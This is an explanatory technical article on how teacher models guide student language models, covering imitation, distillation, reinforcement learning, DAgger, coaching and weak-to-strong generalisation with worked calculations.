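# Coaching versus dictating: how much a teacher model can guide a student model before it limits what the student learns

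## Teachers, students and the two ceilings on what guidance can achieve

In machine learning, a teacher is a model or person that guides a model, called the student, as it learns a task. The guidance can be worked answers to copy, hints, corrections of the student's own attempts, or just a mark of right or wrong. The teacher is often more capable than the student, as when a company uses a large language model to train a small, cheap one. The teacher can also be less capable, and this case matters more as models overtake the people who train them.

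Guidance saves effort because a student that sees a worked solution does not have to find one by chance. But it may also limit the student, since a student that learns only to reproduce its teacher has nothing pushing it past the teacher's level. Trainers can respond by changing how they teach. Their options range from dictating, in which they train the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, to coaching, in which they adapt the help to the student's attempts and train it to succeed rather than to copy the teacher.

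### Imitation and distillation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts.

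In imitation, which practitioners usually call supervised fine-tuning, the trainers collect prompts together with good answers and minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

across the collection. In words: make each token of the given answer as probable as possible, given the tokens before it. Every token counts equally. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, the only judgement of quality lies in somebody's choice of which answers to include.

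Distillation is the version in which a model plays the teacher. The student can learn from answers the teacher has written, or from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, which also shows what else the teacher might have written. To measure how far the student is from that target, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

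The KL divergence is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are equal, grows as they become more different, and depends on which one comes first. Suppose the teacher gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each of them 0.5. The divergence is about 0.37 with the teacher as $P$ and about 0.51 with the student as $P$. The first order, called forward KL, penalises the student for giving too little probability to things the teacher might write. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing things to which the teacher gives little probability (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

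Imitation has a practical weakness because the student always continues from somebody else's text during training, but at test time it continues from its own, including its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose superb moves occur in positions a novice will rarely reach.

### Reinforcement learning

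In reinforcement learning the student makes its own attempts, and training pushes it towards those that earn a reward. The usual objective, which the trainers maximise, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, typically an earlier version of the student. The objective is to raise the average reward of the student's own answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference. The strength of the penalty is set by $\beta$, which some recipes set to zero. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can supply the reward, giving 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

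Much of the research on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for this, an algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO draws a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt an "advantage" based on how it compares with the others.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

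where $G$ is the number of attempts and std their standard deviation. If one attempt in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25, the right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. The update then makes every token of the right attempt more probable and every token of the others less so, within bounds that stop any one batch from moving the student too far.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the student learns nothing from the problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this the "learning cliff" in *Scaf-GRPO*. It is the main reason trainers who use reinforcement learning still want a teacher.

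### From dictating to coaching

A student that works out 7 + 4 × 3 − 5 from left to right gets 7 + 4 = 11, then 11 × 3 = 33, then 33 − 5 = 28, but the correct answer is 14. A teacher can help in at least five ways, ordered from dictating to coaching.

| Form of guidance | What the teacher supplies | What training pushes the student towards |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | "4 × 3 = 12, 7 + 12 = 19, 19 − 5 = 14" | Writing that solution |
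| Partial solution | "4 × 3 = 12", and the student does the rest | A correct ending to a solution that the teacher began |
| Advice in words | "Multiply before you add" | A correct solution of the student's own |
| Token-by-token correction | A score for each token of the student's attempt, worst around "7 + 4 = 11" | What the teacher would have written at each point |
| Grade on the result | 0 for an attempt that ends in 28, 1 for one that ends in 14 | Any attempt that ends in 14 |

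Partial solutions and advice are both hints, which the student sees during training but not at test time. How trainers use these hints matters a good deal. *POPE* (2026) gives the student a hard problem along with the opening of a known solution and rewards the student for finishing it, but never trains the student to write the opening itself. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) divides each reference solution into equal pieces, reveals more of them while the student keeps failing, and removes them once it succeeds.

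Advice leaves the student to do the working. Zhang and colleagues prepared three kinds of hint, tried them from vaguest to most specific, and stopped at the first that led to a correct answer. For the sum above, the hints would be the rule about multiplication, then a plan (find the product, then go from left to right), then a concrete step such as 4 × 3 = 12. A concrete step already gives away part of the solution, so there is no sharp line between advice and partial solutions.

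In token-by-token correction, which researchers call on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher assigns its own probability to each token the student chose. The penalty falls on the tokens where the attempt went wrong. If the mistake was in setting up "33 − 5 =", the wrong answer "28" gets almost no penalty, because a competent teacher would predict the same token at that point. Thinking Machines found this pattern when a small model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The larger teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake, not the final answer. The teacher need not be a larger model. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used one model in both roles, with the teacher's copy seeing a reference solution and the student's copy seeing only the question.

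The scale orders guidance by how much of the work starts with the teacher, not by how much information the guidance contains. A score on every token contains far more information than a line of advice, and a grade contains the least. Token-by-token correction is partly coaching and partly dictating, because it starts from the student's own attempt but trains the student to match the teacher.

### The teacher's level and the student's latent ability

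Copying can at best reproduce the teacher. Song and Zheng write the distillation loss as a sum of two terms, one that depends only on the teacher and one that is the KL divergence from teacher to student. Training can reduce only the divergence. When it reaches zero, the student behaves exactly like the teacher, errors included, so if the teacher solves 60 percent of problems, the student does too. This limit, the teacher ceiling, also applies to on-policy distillation, where the target is still the teacher's probabilities.

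The same argument applies to human teachers. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued in *DeepSeek-R1* that training a model to replicate human reasoning caps its performance at the level of the human examples and keeps it from finding better ways of reasoning that no human would use. It therefore trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with no worked examples.

In practice, students copy their teachers inexactly. A student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, and so end up well below the ceiling. It can also end up above the ceiling if the trainer discards the teacher's wrong answers, which makes the training target better than the teacher, or if the student fails to learn some of the teacher's mistakes.

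When the teacher only grades the student's answers and doesn't supply its own, the limit is instead the student's latent ability, meaning what it could already do with many attempts or the right prompting, before training makes it reliable. Researchers look for this ability by comparing pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, with pass@n, the share that it solves at least once in n attempts. If a model gets a problem right with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt therefore has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

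GRPO can only strengthen successes that turn up in the student's own attempts, so it should mostly convert pass@n into pass@1, and often it does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The untrained model solved 23.5 percent of them on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that untrained models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. On one benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters could solve about 9 percent more of the problems at 128 attempts before training than after it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder case, in which training made the model more reliable but less varied,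 raising pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowering pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.

Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, since a model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest school-level problems that the untrained model solved, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of 25. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) caution in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* that a model that fails all n attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it, but with a low success rate. Any estimate of latent ability therefore depends on the number of attempts.

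Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger teacher can raise the student's ceiling, and a little distillation may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their students worked solutions to just twenty problems per round, then trained them with ordinary GRPO. Ten were problems that the student could solve, but only after slightly more than 32 attempts, and the other ten were just beyond what it could solve in 256. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the untrained models, whereas with GRPO alone it was half a point lower.

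Reinforcement learning without a teacher's solutions may sometimes also widen the range of problems a model can solve. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model with a search tool on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the model solved 77 of 100 questions before training, 81 after reinforcement learning, and 73 after imitating expert solutions to the same training problems. A difference of four questions in 100 is small, and the same reinforcement learning did not change the model's score on mathematics (84 before and after), though mathematics was not part of the training.

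Both extremes therefore limit the student. Dictating can introduce methods the student would never have found, but ties it to the teacher. A student that receives only a grade is free of the teacher but mostly confined to what it could already reach. The forms of guidance in between are attempts to introduce new methods without tying the student to the teacher.

### Stronger teachers, weaker teachers

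With a stronger teacher, nearly all of the guidance is worth learning from, and the risk is that the student copies it too closely. A student that has always seen the first half of a solution may learn to finish solutions but not to start them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*. When hints revealed parts of the answer, training rewards rose sharply, but accuracy on a test without hints did not change.

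A student trained by a weaker teacher may inherit the teacher's errors. Some of the teacher's labels (its answers to the training questions) are wrong, and training by imitation rewards the student for reproducing those along with the right ones. But Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reasoned that a strong model already has a good grasp of many tasks from its earlier training, so the teacher only has to show it which task to perform. If that is right, a strong student could learn from flawed labels and still outperform the teacher that wrote them, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

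Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It takes three scores: the weak teacher's, the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and the same student's after training on correct labels. With scores of 60, 72 and 80 percent,

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{72 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.6$$

The student has closed 60 percent of the gap between its teacher's score and the score it could have reached with perfect instruction. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the teacher, 1 means the bad labels did not lower its score, and a negative value means it did worse than the teacher. The ratio does not show the size of the gap. A teacher at 78, a student at 79.2 and a ceiling of 80 also give 0.6, although the student gained only 1.2 points. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct labels, which researchers have in an experiment but would lack in the situation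 the experiment is meant to represent.

### Supervising models that surpass their supervisors

In that situation, people have to train and check models more capable than themselves. Developers now steer models largely by reinforcing what human evaluators rate highly, which works as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues write that if a model produced a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer could reliably tell whether it was safe to run. People in that position are weak teachers. If they dictate, they may limit the model to their own level or pass on their mistakes. They could grade only the results instead, but they would need to be able to judge them. In experiments on this problem, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes, a weak model stands in for the humans and a strong one for the systems they may have to oversee.

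Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger system. They include giving the overseer more computing power and having two capable systems argue against each other in front of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both as research priorities but warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

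Evidence on how much guidance helps a student, and when it starts to hold the student back, comes from four sources. Mathematical results describe idealised teachers and students. In controlled experiments, researchers vary the help from a stronger teacher or let a weaker one label the data. Oversight experiments test whether weak judges can assess strong systems at all. Developers' accounts of full-scale training runs are the least controlled source, but they cover the models that people actually use.

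## Theory of learning from a better teacher

Much of the theory of learning from a better teacher is about how a student's copying mistakes add up over a long task and what a trainer can do about them. It grew out of robotics and game playing, where researchers call it imitation learning and often call the teacher an expert or an oracle. A step in these theories is one action, such as moving the steering wheel. For a language model, a step is one token, or one turn if the model is an agent that uses tools.

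### How copying errors add up

Suppose a student learns to drive from a recording of what an expert saw and did. In situations like those in the recording, it picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$. Over a drive of $T$ steps one might expect about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length instead. Let $J$ now stand for the total cost of a drive, with each step costing between 0 and 1, so that lower is better. Then

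$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The first mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went. The recording has no examples from there, so the student may get every later step wrong too. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and can lead to up to $T$ wrong steps.

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 10. The larger figure is a worst case, but some tasks come within a factor of about two of it. One example is a string of binary digits in which each digit follows from the one before, so an error makes every later digit wrong until a second error cancels it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for a sequence-prediction problem that fits this case. With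 these numbers, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

### DAgger: labelling the states the student reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The trainer first trains a student on the teacher's demonstrations, as before. Then the student drives, and the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The trainer adds these labels to the data, retrains the student on all the data so far, and repeats. In early rounds the teacher can also drive part of the time, because a beginner gets into situations that will not matter once it can drive. The teacher's share of the driving then falls towards zero. This is an early example of fading, the gradual withdrawal of guidance as the student improves.

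The guarantee is now

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that students reach during training. The new quantity, $u$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. To prove the main part of the bound, Ross and colleagues imagine a drive in which the student handles the first few steps and the teacher the rest. Moving the handover one step later costs at most $u$ times the chance that student and teacher disagree at that step. After $T$ such moves the student is driving the whole way, at an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$.

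If a mistake takes at most two steps to repair, $u$ is 2 and the extra cost in the example above is 0.2, plus the constant. If the car can go over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. DAgger therefore helps most in tasks where a competent teacher could recover from the student's errors. It also needs a teacher who can answer questions about any state, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

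The method carries over to language models quite directly. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats the student's unfinished text as the state and the teacher's next-token probabilities as the label. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used DAgger to train agents that repair software. Either the student or a larger teacher acted at each turn, with the teacher acting less often as training went on. The student always trained on the action the teacher would have chosen. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests for the repairs, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3 and 29.8 percent, compared with 23.4 and 26.2 percent for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to early training, when a weak student working alone soon goes wrong and the teacher ends up scoring hopeless attempts.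 The advantage was smaller, at one and three points, on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection.

### When the teacher is too good to imitate

DAgger's guarantee is only useful if $\epsilon$ is small, which requires that some version of the student can match the teacher closely. *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (He, Daumé and Eisner, 2012) gives two reasons why this may fail. The student may be too simple to represent the teacher's behaviour, or the teacher may have information that the student can't infer from its observations.

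The test problem had both difficulties. A program has to classify an item, such as an image of a digit, but is penalized for each measurement it takes, so it has to choose which ones to take. The oracle has the right answer and can choose the one measurement that will confirm it. The student does not have the answer, so nothing in its information explains that choice, and the same choice may look arbitrary on the next item.

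He and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a coach. In a state $s$, the coach demonstrates what they call the hope action:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_a \; \big[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{score}(s,a) - L(s,a)\big]$$

The score measures how strongly the current student favours action $a$, and $L$ is the action's loss, or how bad it is for the task. The coach looks for an action that is good and that the student is already inclined to take. The number $\lambda$ sets how far the coach gives way to the student's inclinations, and at $\lambda = 0$ the coach is simply the oracle. With three possible actions, the calculation might look like this:

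| Action | Student's score | Loss | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's choice | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Student's favourite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 | −0.81 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the coach demonstrates the compromise, which is much better than the student's favourite and nearly as easy for the student to learn. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it demonstrates the best action instead. The switch between the two happens at $\lambda = 2/7$, or about 0.29. Above $\lambda = 7$ the coach is too lenient and demonstrates the student's favourite, even though that action is bad.

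In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 0 in the first round, when the student had no preferences yet, and 1 in the second, then fell by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) each round. If the student's scores stayed as they are in the table, the coach's target would be the compromise in rounds two and three and the oracle's choice from round four on.

Theorem 4 of the paper gives the guarantee. After a number of rounds of order $uT\log T$, at least one of the students trained along the way satisfies

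$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{oracle}) + uT\tilde{\epsilon} + O(1)$$

This is DAgger's bound with $\epsilon$ replaced by $\tilde{\epsilon}$, the lowest average loss any student of the given kind could achieve against the coach's choices. $\tilde{\epsilon}$ should be smaller than $\epsilon$ because the coach's choices are easier to learn.

Over many rounds, though, coaching improves the bound only slightly. With a fixed schedule like the one above, $\lambda$ becomes small enough after a fixed number of rounds that the coach agrees with the oracle everywhere. The easy early rounds then make up a shrinking share of the average, and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ approaches the loss against the oracle itself. Lowering $\lambda$ more slowly keeps the targets easy for longer but requires more rounds.

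In the experiments, coaching made training steadier, which is a better reason to use it. On the digit data, DAgger improved sharply in the second round, while the coached student took smaller steps and ended with a higher reward. Coaching did better in almost all settings across three datasets. Even with easier intermediate targets, the coached students fell far short of the oracle. He and colleagues attribute this gap to the simple linear rule the students used to make choices.

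Theorem 4 also limits only how far the student can fall behind the oracle. Like DAgger's guarantee, it does not ensure that the student will ever do better than the oracle. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes this point about a similar bound for web-browsing agents, where a student may outperform its teacher but the bound does not guarantee it.

### A dial between copying and reward

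To be sure of passing the teacher, a student needs some information about success that does not come from the teacher's own behaviour. A reward can supply it. The trainer can take the usual reinforcement-learning objective and use the teacher as the reference model, so that for each prompt the student $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

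The best possible student has a simple form. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces versions of the formula through physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and proves it with little more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Start by defining

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of this definition and substituting it into the objective gives

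$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the student. The last term can only lower the total, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best student. Its probability for each answer is the teacher's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

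Suppose the teacher gives the right answer with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The teacher's odds of being right are 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ this factor is about 2.7, and the student is right with probability 0.23. At $\beta = 0.25$ the factor is about 55, and the student's probability rises to 0.86. At $\beta = 0.1$ the probability is over 0.99. The student nearly copies the teacher when $\beta$ is very large, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it gives only the highest-reward answers among those the teacher might give.

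This guarantee differs in kind from DAgger's. A student could always copy the teacher exactly and earn the teacher's average reward with no penalty, so the best student must earn at least as much. This assumes that the reward measures the right thing, because the formula raises the probability of any high-reward answer, including a wrong one that the checker accepts.

If the teacher gives the right answer probability 0, the student stays at 0 for every positive $\beta$, because zero times anything is zero. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. With a starting probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 0.02 at $\beta = 0.1$. That figure assumes an ideal optimiser, whereas a student practising by trial and error from the teacher's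 probabilities would need about a million attempts to succeed once.

On-policy distillation is a special case of the same formula. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that it uses $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The reference can be, for example, the student's starting point. The solution is $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$. Giving this reward a larger weight (reward extrapolation) moves the target beyond the teacher.

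The formula does not determine $\beta$. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which also turns a teacher's probabilities into a reward, tried several fixed strengths for the KL penalty and found that the best one differed between teacher–student pairs. Using a single $\beta$ also means trusting all of the teacher's actions equally. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) instead weights each of the teacher's actions by its effect on the student's expected reward, assuming that the student continues alone from there. An excellent first move gets a negative weight if the student is likely to mishandle the steps that follow.

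When nobody can write down a reward, the student may be able to infer one from the teacher's behaviour and pursue it more effectively than the teacher did. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved that the student will outperform the teacher if the teacher falls short of the best possible performance by more than the combined effect of two errors, one in the inferred reward and one in the student's pursuit of it. Errors in the reward add up over long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1 percent less than the one before, and an error of 0.01 per step in the inferred reward, the teacher must be more than 2 points below the best possible total for the guarantee to hold. Inferring a reward therefore gives the student room to improve on a mediocre teacher, but almost none to improve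 on a nearly perfect one.

### When closer imitation undoes progress

Trainers often combine imitation with correct answers, for instance by training an image classifier on both the true labels and a teacher's probabilities. At some point the two can conflict. In *Learning Beyond Full Imitation*, Yuan and Tao (2026) worked out exactly when this happens.

Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the alternatives are a fox and a dog.

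| | Cat (correct) | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Student | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Student after learning the teacher's ranking | 0.946 | 0.023 | 0.032 |

The student already separates the cat from both alternatives better than its teacher does. It considers "cat" about 13 times as likely as "fox" and 30 times as likely as "dog", whereas the teacher's ratios are 1.6 and 1.1. Yuan and Tao ask whether the student can move closer to the teacher, as measured by forward KL, without reducing either of its leads. They prove that this is impossible if and only if the student gives every wrong class no more probability than the teacher does. Here the student gives "fox" 0.07 and "dog" 0.03, while the teacher gives them 0.25 and 0.35, so any step towards the teacher's full set of probabilities must give up some of what the student has learned.

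The proof rests on an identity. Let $p$ be the student's current probabilities, $p'$ its probabilities after some change and $t$ the teacher's, and let $\Delta M_j$ be the change in the student's lead over wrong class $j$, on a logarithmic scale. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,p') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') + \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} (t_j - p_j)\,\Delta M_j$$

If no lead shrinks and $t_j$ is at least $p_j$ for every wrong class, no term on the right can be negative, so every such change takes the student further from the teacher. But if some $p_j$ is larger than $t_j$, the student can lower its score for that class, which both increases the correct class's lead over it and brings the student closer to the teacher.

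A blocked student can still learn something. In the example, the teacher rates "dog" as more likely than "fox", by 7 to 5, and the student ranks them the other way round. The student can adopt the teacher's ratio if it also becomes more confident that the picture shows a cat, as in the last row of the table. The lead of "cat" over "dog" stays at 30, and its lead over "fox" rises to 42. The KL divergence from the teacher, the usual measure of imitation, worsens from 0.85 to 1.10, even though the student has learned the one useful thing the teacher still had to offer.

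Blocking is common. Yuan and Tao trained an image classifier on labels alone and compared it with a stronger teacher on 2,000 images, each in eight versions. Imitation was blocked in 50 percent of cases after 20 passes through the training data and in 59 percent after 60. Their method avoids the conflict by keeping the label training intact and taking from the teacher only the relations among wrong classes. It improved accuracy only modestly, reaching 88.05 percent on a 100-class image benchmark, against 87.58 for standard distillation and 87.37 for labels alone.

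### Imitating first and practising afterwards

A trainer can also avoid the conflict by dropping the teacher partway through training. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, analysed one such method, LOKI ("locally optimal search after K-step imitation"). The student imitates the teacher for $K$ updates, with the teacher labelling the states the student reaches, and then switches permanently to ordinary reinforcement learning.

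LOKI picks $K$, the update at which imitation stops, at random within a range. Imitation may not improve the student at every update, and the theory only shows that students along the way are close to the teacher on average, so a fixed stopping point might be a bad one. Because the stopping point is random, the average guarantee implies that the student's expected cost at the switch is at most $J(\text{teacher}) + \Delta$. The gap $\Delta$ is small if the student can represent the teacher and imitates for long enough. LOKI makes later stopping points more likely. In the experiments, the probability of stopping at update $n$ was proportional to $n^3$, and the latest stopping point was twice the earliest, so the latest was eight times as likely as the earliest.

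From then on, the student does almost as well as if reinforcement learning had started from the teacher. It can outperform the teacher because it now learns to maximize the reward, but the theory guarantees only a local optimum, a point that no small change would improve. The starting point can therefore still affect where the student ends up.

Cheng and colleagues tested LOKI on simulated robots, including a pendulum, a hopping leg, two-legged walkers and an arm. The teachers were policies (rules for choosing actions) whose reinforcement learning had stopped early. The two-dimensional walker's teacher had trained for 100 rounds, and a student that only imitated it caught up in about 15 rounds but never overtook it. LOKI improved just as fast at first, kept improving after the switch to reinforcement learning, and eventually matched a student that had started reinforcement learning as an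 exact copy of the teacher. These results are averages over 25 random starts.

LOKI switches at the same moment for everything the student is learning. Yuan and Tao's results suggest this is crude, since imitation can be blocked on one example while the student still has a lot to copy on another.

### Where language models depart from the theory

The $T^2$ bound may overstate the error of language models. It counts mistakes one step at a time, whereas the standard imitation loss adds up log probabilities over a whole answer and so measures how well the student matches the full sequence. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with this loss, the number of demonstrations a student needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. Their result requires a limit on the total reward for the task and a student that uses the same parameters at every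 step, as language models do. They also show that methods like DAgger cannot do better without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to copy.

But Foster and colleagues also assume that the student can represent the teacher exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when it can't, as when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. Even if some setting of the student's parameters would bring it close to the teacher, training on next tokens can settle on a different one, and the worst-case gap grows in proportion to the number of tokens. They show that this affects every objective that adds up losses token by token, including those in DAgger-style methods. The data contains the information needed to avoid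 the problem, but they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can fully exploit it. The old warning about length therefore still applies when a small student copies long answers from a much larger teacher.

Other assumptions are hard to meet. The guarantees for DAgger, coaching and LOKI's imitation phase rely on a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. For language models, these theorems can help explain why a method might work, but they don't guarantee that it will. The blocking theorem assumes a single correct class, but a sentence can usually continue in many acceptable ways. All of the theorems cover only the kind of task the student trained on, so they don't guarantee anything about unfamiliar problems.

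Coaching is also hard to apply to language models. Finding the hope action requires a loss for every possible action, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and often gets only a mark on the final answer. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with whole answers. When the student gets a problem wrong, a larger model changes the attempt as little as possible to make it correct, and the student learns to prefer the corrected version. Like the hope action, the corrected version is good for the task and close to what the student would have done anyway. The attempts and corrections change as the student does.

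Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the student's shortfall grows linearly with the length of the answer when the larger model makes small edits to the student's answer, as with DAgger, and quadratically when it replaces the answer, as with plain copying. Their experiments used students with 7 and 8 billion parameters and problems that the students had failed in all 16 attempts. When they replaced the minimal corrections with reference solutions written without regard to the student's attempt, their measure of how well the student kept its earlier abilities fell from 0.916 to 0.744.

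## Theory of learning from a weaker teacher

A guarantee that the student stays close to its teacher is of little use when the teacher is the weaker of the two. The trainer wants the student to learn what the teacher gets right and ignore what it gets wrong, but can't tell from the labels which is which. The student can outperform the teacher only if something makes the teacher's errors harder to learn than the truth. Theorists have found several mechanisms that can do this, mostly by studying models simple enough to calculate the errors exactly.

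### Errors the student cannot express

The simplest case is a student that is unable to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a pretrained network whose internal features stay fixed. Training adjusts only a final layer, which combines the features into a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. The student sees inputs with the teacher's labels and settles on the combination that fits them best. The average squared difference that remains between student and teacher is the misfit, and Charikar and colleagues proved that

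$$\text{error(student)} \le \text{error(teacher)} - \text{misfit}$$

where each error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it still disagrees with it.

Suppose a model answers two questions with a number each, which makes it a point in the plane. The true answers are 1 and 0, and the teacher answers 0.6 to both. The student's features let it give any answer to the first question but only 0 to the second, so it can reach only points on the horizontal axis. The one closest to the teacher is (0.6, 0). Adding up the squared differences (averaging would halve every figure) gives:

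| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.4² + 0.6² | 0.52 |
| Misfit | 0.6² | 0.36 |
| Student's error | 0.4² | 0.16 |

The truth, the teacher and the student form a triangle with its right angle at the student, so 0.16 = 0.52 − 0.36 follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The student copied the teacher's error on the first question but not the one on the second, which it could not express. If its features let it reach the whole plane, it would move to (0.6, 0.6) and copy the teacher exactly, so the misfit and the gain would both be 0.

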